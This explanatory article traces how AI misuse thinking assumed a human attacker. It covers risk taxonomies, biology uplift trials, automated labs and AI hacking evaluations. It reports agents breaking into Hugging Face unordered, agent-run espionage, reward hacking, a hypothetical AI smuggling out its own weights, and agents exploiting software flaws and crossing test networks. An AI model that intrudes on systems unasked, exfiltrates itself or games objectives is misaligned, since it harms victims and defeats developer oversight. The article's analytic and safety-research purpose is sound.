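# AI agents that carry out attacks themselves, and the assumption of a human attacker

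## How arguments about AI misuse came to assume a human attacker, 2016–2023

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. Writers on the subject long had one kind of case in mind, in which someone who wants to break into a company's computers asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot explains a technique or drafts some code, and the person carries out the attack. An AI agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, can carry out the attack itself. It can look for a way in, try another if that fails, and copy the data out while the person who started it does something else. Agents did most of the work of the intrusions in an espionage campaign that came to light in 2025. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had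 ordered an attack.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give a harmless example of an agent at work. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks, sold novelty metal cubes below cost and tried to contact the company's security team, all without a person choosing those steps. Gardhouse and colleagues use the example to argue that regulation written before agents rested on the assumption that a human user always stands between an AI system and its effects on the world. Arguments about misuse rested on a similar assumption.

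### The four roles of a human attacker

The human-attacker assumption is that every AI-enabled attack has a person behind it who chooses the goal, supplies the skill and labour, approves the steps and can be held accountable for the result. Hardly anyone gave arguments for it, presumably because nobody had seen any other kind of attack.

An intrusion usually runs through the same stages: choosing a target, scouting, breaking in, spreading inside, and taking data or doing damage. Choosing the goal means deciding to attack and for what purpose. Every stage takes skill and labour, and these are the most demanding part, since someone has to know how to get past a defence and someone has to put in the days or weeks of work. Between stages, the attacker reviews what the scouting found and approves going on or stops. Afterwards, the person answers for the result if investigators find them.

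People have always been able to divide these roles. A gang leader picks the victim, a hired programmer does the work, and the police may catch only one of them. But each role still belonged to a person, and society's defences developed around that fact. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, credit norms, laws and police forces with keeping deliberate severe harm fairly rare. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) These institutions prevent attacks and also discourage them, because most people do not want to go to prison, but the threat of prison cannot deter an attack that no person decided to carry out.

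AI agents can replace people in an attack one role at a time. The four roles are choosing the goal, supplying the skill, doing the labour and giving approvals. An ordered attack is one that a person decided to make, even if software supplied the skill, did the labour and gave most of the approvals. An unordered attack is an intrusion by an AI agent that no person decided to make. For any incident, one can therefore ask which of the four roles a person still filled.

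### A simple model of misuse

Most of the older reasoning about misuse turns on uplift: the increase in a person's chance of causing a given harm that comes from having an AI system, compared with the same person without it. If someone would succeed once in a hundred tries alone and three times in a hundred with a chatbot, the uplift is two percentage points. To get from there to a risk for society, one multiplies:

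*expected harm = number of willing attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people are willing to attack, each tries five times a year, one try in a hundred works, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If uplift raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to $3 million a year.

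Other factors do not stay constant, and Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had already explained why in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Cheap automation lets more people carry out attacks. Because software copies easily, each attacker can also attack more often and target victims who were previously not worth the effort. They also expected people to become more willing to attack, because an attacker who works through a machine is harder to trace and feels further away from the victim. They offered indirect evidence on distance, noting that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

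Their main example was spear phishing, which is fraud using messages written for a particular recipient. It works better than mass mailing but takes hours of skilled work, so an attacker has to choose between making more attempts and making each one more likely to succeed. Suppose that in a 40-hour week a fraudster could write ten tailored messages, of which one works, or send 10,000 generic ones, of which one also works. Software that could tailor all 10,000 as well as the fraudster does, in the same week, would yield a thousand victims. The gain would come from saved labour, since the fraudster would know no more than before.

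In biology, the argument relied on the number of people able to carry out an attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It assumes that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so AI assistants that multiply the number of skilled people by some factor multiply the risk by the same factor. But this holds only if the newcomers are as likely as the experts to want a pandemic and to succeed in causing one, and a novice with an assistant may well fail where a virologist would not. The argument is still right that AI assistance raises the risk, because some people would attack if they could, and assistance gives some of them a chance of success they didn't have before.

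However it is calculated, the number of willing attackers is a number of people. If it is zero, the model puts expected harm at zero, no matter how capable the AI is. The model therefore gives the wrong answer for an attack that nobody ordered, such as the one on Hugging Face, and changing the other three terms cannot fix this. The model would need a separate product that starts from the number of agents at work and the chance that any of them starts an intrusion without being asked.

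### Accidents, malicious use and structure, 2016–2019

Arguments about misuse left out cases without a human attacker partly because researchers discussed them in a separate literature on accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. It listed security among several other worthy concerns but set it aside. Its running example was an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. This is an example of reward hacking, which means reaching a high score on a task by a route the designers did not intend. The problem comes from a badly specified objective and involves no attacker or criminal owner.

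Amodei and colleagues also remarked that a system that only gives people recommendations can do limited harm, whereas an autonomous system can act directly and do harm that people may not be able to correct or oversee. In 2016, they were referring to machines that control industrial processes.

Two years later, Brundage and colleagues addressed malicious use. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, but considered only scenarios in which an individual or an organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. They left unintended harm to the AI safety literature. They also excluded harm from interactions between actors with no malicious intent, such as rival developers who cut corners on safety to stay ahead,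 though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicts that AI will help with hacking, either autonomously or alongside people. It notes that some malicious software already has to work without orders because it runs on machines that no outside signal can reach. One of its invented scenarios is an incident report from Berlin, in which a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own robots, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, drives up to her and explodes. Nobody approves the final step, but the investigators still take it for granted that there is a human perpetrator. They trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, find that the buyer paid cash, and regret that they have no further leads.

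In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that by 2019 people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accidents as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They argued that people who use these categories consider only the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They proposed adding structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions and can't be traced to a single culprit or malfunction.

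Their best example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so a better vision system would not have prevented the death. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

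The division was useful in practice because each class had its own remedy. To prevent misuse, one changes a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access. To prevent accidents, one needs more patient, competent or cautious engineers and systems that people can inspect. Structural risk calls for regulation, liability rules and agreements between states, since replacing any single person would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is a good one, and it shows how the assumption of a human attacker shaped policy. If every attack has a person behind it, keeping dangerous tools away from bad people is a complete strategy, at least in theory.

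### Krueger's objection to the dichotomy

The third class did not catch on everywhere, and in January 2023 Krueger (2023) criticized the older pair in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong. (An "x-risk" is an existential risk, such as human extinction.) Krueger argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also objected to "misuse" because it suggests that someone intended the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In Krueger's view, most people are only somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger thought most existential risk from AI was structural in this sense, like climate change, and added that a structural risk may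 also involve an AI out of control.

Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that in engineering it normally refers to a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, later the first-named author of the Google DeepMind plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while still blaming Boeing. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if no one in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

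Steven Byrnes defended the distinction. He wrote that newcomers need to hear the difference between an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that does so because they wished it. In his experience, newcomers assume the second case even after he has explained 25 times that he means the first. This is one person's impression, but it is among the most direct reports of the human-attacker assumption from the period. For mixed cases, Rob Bensinger suggested that if a would-be dictator builds an AI and cannot steer it, the result should count as an accident, because what the dictator wanted no longer makes any difference. Another participant, zeshen, thought the categories were worth keeping because they help in finding remedies, and compared a death from a real gun mistaken for a prop with a school shooting and with a war. Krueger replied that AI is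 very unlike guns, and that a known side effect is not an accident.

The critics had the stronger case on vocabulary, since people do get blamed for accidents. But Krueger's underlying complaint still holds, and Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy for AGI catastrophes, because two armies might each use AI as intended and together wipe out humanity. The dichotomy encourages people to treat whether anyone wanted the harm and who should be held responsible for it as a single question. In terms of the four roles, a company that chose no harmful goal can still be the one that should be held responsible.

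### Rogue AIs, misalignment and the scheme in 2026

Five months after Krueger's post, Hendrycks and colleagues published their overview, which divided catastrophic risks into four classes by cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). The overview discusses agents under malicious use. A month after the release of the model GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity and attain immortality. ChaosGPT gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or hack computers. Although the agent did all the work, the case counted as malicious use because a person had chosen the goal.

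The rogue AI category, by contrast, concerned the difficulty of controlling a technology "more intelligent than we are". The scheme therefore included attacks without a human attacker, but mostly by future machines. An agent of moderate ability that breaks into someone's server during an ordinary task does not fit easily. The closest category is what Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming, the pursuit of a flawed objective to extremes, which closely resembles the cleaning robot's trick.

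Shah and colleagues rearranged the classes again in 2025, this time by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" here covers any harm whose reason lies in the system or its training, including a badly chosen reward, even if the model could not put that reason into words. Mistakes are harms that the AI did not know would follow, such as offending a user with a joke when nobody had told the AI that the user was at a funeral. Structural risks come from the interaction of many parties, none of them solely at fault.

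Under this definition, reward hacking, a model case of an accident in 2016, now falls under misalignment, which has the heading "The AI is an adversary". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same line and reserves "accident" for harm that neither people nor AI systems foresaw. But Shah and colleagues still listed autonomous hacking under misuse. They foresaw AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and described the danger as letting "any motivated threat actor" work on a larger scale.

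The proposed remedies still differ by class of risk. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues would train models to refuse harmful requests, vet users, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Against misalignment, they would supervise training more closely and then treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does. They note that the areas overlap and do not cover every possibility. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, which would require both sets of measures. The two sets can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that does what people want is also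 useful to people who want to do terrible things.

The most official version of the scheme is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. It has three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy). The schemes line up fairly well, though the columns are only approximate.

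| Source | Year | A person intends the harm | The system or its makers go wrong | Incentives and society at large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | set aside | accidents | set aside |
| Brundage and colleagues | 2018 | malicious use | set aside | set aside |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | 2019 | misuse | accidents | structural risk |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | malicious use | organisational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
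| Shah and colleagues | 2025 | misuse | misalignment, mistakes | structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | malicious use | malfunctions, including loss of control | systemic risks |

Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Their demanding definition of loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026, on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, collected other definitions, several of which refer only to a failure of human oversight, and complained that hardly anyone defines control itself. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which means people can lose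 some control to AI far below superhuman level.

An intermediate definition is more useful for judging actual intrusions. Under this definition, loss of control means AI systems acting outside what their developers or users authorised, in ways those people fail to prevent or stop. If an agent breaks into another company's network against its developer's wishes and the developer halts it a few days later, the incident meets this definition but not the one in the international report.

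## Uplift studies, and AI agents that take over research steps in biology, 2023–2026

Researchers measure uplift by comparing groups, because someone who has done a task with an AI system cannot then do it for the first time without one. They recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and the same amount of time, and count how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more skilled than the other, so if the groups are large and the AI group does clearly better, the AI is probably the reason. The group without AI can usually still use the internet, since a would-be attacker would have it anyway.

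Many of these studies concern biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they pick a harmless task that calls for similar skills. How much they can learn about a real attack depends on the task they pick.

Organisations also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the American research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word only for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. The guidelines also list ways a trial can go wrong, such as control participants secretly using AI or models changing halfway through. Both happened in the trials of 2025, though on a small scale.

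### Written plans, 2023–2024

In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) credit the exercise with first raising the question of uplift. But it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the class would have got as far with a search engine.

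RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled study in January 2024. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), participants played the attackers and drew up plans, some with a chatbot and some without. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were, and RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 biology experts and students worked on similar planning tasks with either GPT-4 or the internet alone. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, which OpenAI called "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

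Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as definitive. RAND had recruited only 15 groups, so its study could have missed a moderate effect. Both studies also tested only written work, and a person who can write a sound plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a real laboratory, 2025

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) measured how well novices carried out laboratory work with and without AI. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, had about three days to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with AI and one without. After a second attempt, the totals were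 four with AI and three without.

With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead of that size or larger about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot, and some of its most useful results are observations. For example, when they tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment did not have.

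*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, all with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and network.

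The participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do laboratory work or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a measured uplift of minus 1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes in all, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

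The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was far harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results leaned towards the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one step. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a clear main result would. Still, it makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 chatbots unlikely, at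 least for beginners at this kind of work.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and counted four new frontier models launched while it ran. The organiser also noted that such a trial measures a combination of what the model can do and how well people use it. Participants did not always use the models well, and two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial covered only novices. Experts may well be more dangerous users, but trials with teams of them would be much harder to run.

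Some people took the result as proof that tacit knowledge matters. This is skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily write down, such as keeping samples free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered another explanation, based on the participants' chat logs and notebooks. In the DNA task, people first had to choose the right pieces, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having done this correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so lab work seemed to have stopped nearly four in five.

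According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, about twice the earlier rate. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, but part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice, which better models can fix.

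In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. That is less than the fivefold increase that comes from multiplying the number of attackers by their chance of success. The lower figure makes sense if much of the danger comes from people who are already skilled, or if novices would still fail at steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

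### Novices at a computer, 2025

AI made a much clearer difference when the whole task could be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or by a factor of about 3.5. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

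The novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They did no better than the control group on one long virology task, perhaps because everyone had received the paper that explained the method. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

Chan and colleagues infer from the 2025 trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. They caution against directly comparing the estimates, which come from trials with different tasks, participants and definitions of success.

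### When an agent does the whole task

In the trials described so far, a person did the task and the AI gave advice. A person's chance of success without AI depends on their skill. How much advice raises that chance also depends on skill, because the person has to ask sensible questions, notice wrong answers and act on right ones. For this reason, Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from chatbots than complete beginners do.

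Now suppose that an AI agent can do the whole task and succeeds with chance *q*. A person who simply hands the task over succeeds with chance *q*, whatever their skill, so

*uplift from handing over = q − p(skill)*

The gain from handing a task to an agent is largest for the least skilled people. It is negative for anyone better at the task than the agent, who should keep the task. The following figures are invented, with *q* set at 45%.

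| Person | Chance alone | Chance with advice | Chance if the agent does it | Uplift from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 45% | 44 points |
| Student | 10% | 18% | 45% | 35 points |
| Expert | 40% | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

Working alone, the expert is 39 points ahead of the novice. Advice widens the lead to 47 points, because the expert makes better use of it. If both hand the task to an agent, the lead disappears. If only the novice does, and the expert keeps the task and takes advice, the expert leads by 5 points. In a trial of chatbots with novices, the uplift would be 2 points, which is too small to detect in a trial the size of Active Site's. Such a trial would also not measure the 44 points that the same novices could gain from an agent.

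There is some evidence that people already do better by handing work over to AI. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, compared with 33% for experts without AI and 25% for novices with AI. Novices who deferred more to the models also tended to do better. On one very hard set of general questions, however, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants had found questions from that set posted in full online, which may account for part of the novices' lead.

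*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether the user's knowledge still matters. The researchers had agents based on seven models operate specialised design software, and varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped in some cases, but not reliably across models and tasks, as one would roughly expect if *q* depended little on the user. The value of *q* was also well below 100%, since most agents could not do the tasks consistently, often because they mishandled data. Some models frequently refused, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. A person who hands over a task therefore still needs to know how to set up an agent, and perhaps how to tell a good result from a bad one.

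If no person is involved, as in an unordered attack, there is no control group, so there is nothing to subtract from *q*. Researchers can still estimate *q* by giving agents a task and counting successes, as they do in hacking tests. They would also have to measure how often agents start such a task unasked, which uplift trials do not do. Safety thresholds that AI companies define as uplift to a person have the same problem.

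At least one recent trial with people has dropped the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Some used Anthropic's Fable 5 and others used the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This comparison is a useful measure of progress between models, but it can't show how much either group gained over people working without AI.

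### Agents that run experiments

Agents were carrying out chemistry experiments before most of these trials began. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues presented Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 designed chemical reactions, ran them on automated equipment and improved them. Another system, ChemCrow, combined GPT-4 with chemistry software and a robotic platform to plan and run syntheses. People supplied the aims and built the equipment for both systems. Chan and colleagues treat both as early demonstrations that agents can plan and carry out physical experiments.

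Chan and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a pipetting robot. The robot assembled DNA, and laboratory checks confirmed that the DNA had the expected sequence. In BioMARS, agents write the procedures and watch for errors while a two-armed robot grows cells. The results were comparable to those of people working by hand. Almost a third of the Active Site novices who had AI failed at growing cells, so a robot that does it well removes an obstacle.

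A much larger project connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that runs experiments on instructions received over the internet, operated by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make protein more cheaply in mixtures that contain no living cells. GPT-5 proposed the mixtures, robots prepared them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI says the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the paper on the project, reports a cost per gram 40% below the previous best and 27% more protein per litre.

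OpenAI and Ginkgo chose the aim, and Ginkgo's robots handled the materials. According to R&D World, the robots also measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 interpreted the readings, with minimal human intervention over six months. Checking the results was therefore mostly automatic too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. One is that the task suited automation unusually well, because success depended on a few numbers that machines could measure and there were no living cells to keep healthy.

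Anthropic's work on protein design shows how much an agent can do before it needs a laboratory. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *AI Scientists「终极大考」*, reports that Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours. After a selection step, a laboratory tested 211 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, and 17 of those (about 8%) bound to their targets as intended.

None of these agents decided for itself what to work on. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked. Designing one would be much harder than optimising a harmless mixture or designing a protein that binds to a target, because a dangerous pathogen would need several further properties at once, such as the ability to spread between people.

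### Why laboratories slow agents down

Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so an agent can act, see the result and try again without human help. In biology, someone or something has to handle the samples. Suppose the agent in the invented example does only the planning, with the same 45% chance of getting it right, and the novice completes the bench work 5% of the time and the expert 80%. Their overall chances of success are then about 2% and 36%, so the gap between them returns. An automated laboratory can close it again, but only for work its machines can do.

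Automation similarly reduces the need for hands-on skill. Once a company's engineers have built the skill into the equipment, every later user benefits, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. Somebody still has to make the machines work for an unusual procedure. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

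Feedback is harder to speed up. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost at once and at negligible cost. A biological test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question. This matters a great deal for an agent that usually fails. With a 5% chance of success per attempt (again an invented figure), 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Those attempts might take an afternoon on a computer, but more than a year in a laboratory if each takes three weeks.

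Ginkgo's robots partly avoided this by testing thousands of mixtures in parallel, but the project still averaged about a month per round. Parallel testing helps most when the agent already knows what to vary, and less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Agents are still weak at choosing experiments one after another in this way. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents real laboratory records that stopped just before a decision by the scientists, and had them choose the next step. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's own decisions, so a sensible but different choice could score badly. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and tests with one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed.

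Even reading results can be difficult. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, because tests built from published figures may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work.

The need for controlled materials is the barrier that automated laboratories reduce least. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues consider this a natural place for a safeguard because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. They also describe gaps in the screening and warn that desktop machines for making DNA could let users bypass these companies.

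A laboratory that people operate over the internet puts another company between the agent and the materials. That company can check the customer, require a person to approve risky steps, or refuse the work, but whether it does depends on its own rules. An agent that breaks into a computer network needs no materials, so it never has to get past a supplier or a laboratory.

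## AI agents in hacking tests, 2024–2026

Testers build a target and let an agent attack it many times to estimate *q*, the agent's chance of completing a whole hacking task by itself. A person still chooses the goal in these tests, but the agent supplies the skill and labour, and nobody has to approve its steps.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, began testing hacking ability in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, then moved on to puzzles and later to simulated networks. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

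### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a puzzle called capture the flag. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small program or website that has a security weakness. If the agent submits the right string, it has almost certainly got past the protection. Each puzzle tests one or two skills, and a computer can mark it instantly.

In the second kind of test, the agent receives a known flaw in real software and has to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. This is often the harder part of an attack, because a flaw may only crash a program, and the attacker has to find a way to get from the crash to reading private files or running commands.

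A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The agent has to scout the network, break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it controls the part of the network the testers named. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its runs, while one with a 98% success rate per step will finish about 52%. These figures are rough because real agents can retry failed steps, but they help explain how a modest gain in reliability can take a model from almost never crossing a network to crossing it in half its attempts.

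### Published flaws and small networks, 2024–2025

In early 2024, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 agents break into mock websites without telling them which flaw to look for. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that the agents did much worse when the researchers withheld reference documents or detailed instructions.

The same group then tested agents on real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). They collected 15 publicly known flaws that some users would not yet have fixed. They gave a single GPT-4 agent tools and the published description of each flaw, and left it to work alone. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5, the open models they tried and commercial scanning programs exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

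Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15. The agent could exploit flaws that others had found but could seldom find its own. This limitation is less of an obstacle to attackers because anyone can read the descriptions and many organisations are slow to install fixes. The percentages are imprecise because the test included only 15 flaws. In a follow-up study, teams of agents that passed messages to one another exploited some flaws that nobody had yet published.

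Networks were harder for agents to attack. In *Incalmo* (2025), Singer and colleagues built 40 test networks and found that leading models mostly could not get through them, even with the best techniques then available. They then added a software layer, also named Incalmo, that let the model choose broad actions, such as scouting a network or moving to another machine, and turned each choice into exact commands for the hacking tools. With this layer, agents reached the valuable data in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

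The layer mattered more than the size of the model, since small models with it also got through most of the networks. No person steered the attacks, but Singer and colleagues had already built a good deal of human skill into the software, much as Ginkgo's engineers had built laboratory skill into their robots.

### How long a task agents can complete

Before April 2025, no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of them. Scores on a fixed set of puzzles stop being informative as they approach 100%, so AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete.

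AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that it completes four times out of five. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then

*horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)*

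In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. At that rate, 16 minutes would become about 45 minutes in a year. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would turn 16 minutes into 94 minutes over the same period. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

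It also could not measure how far ahead they were, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

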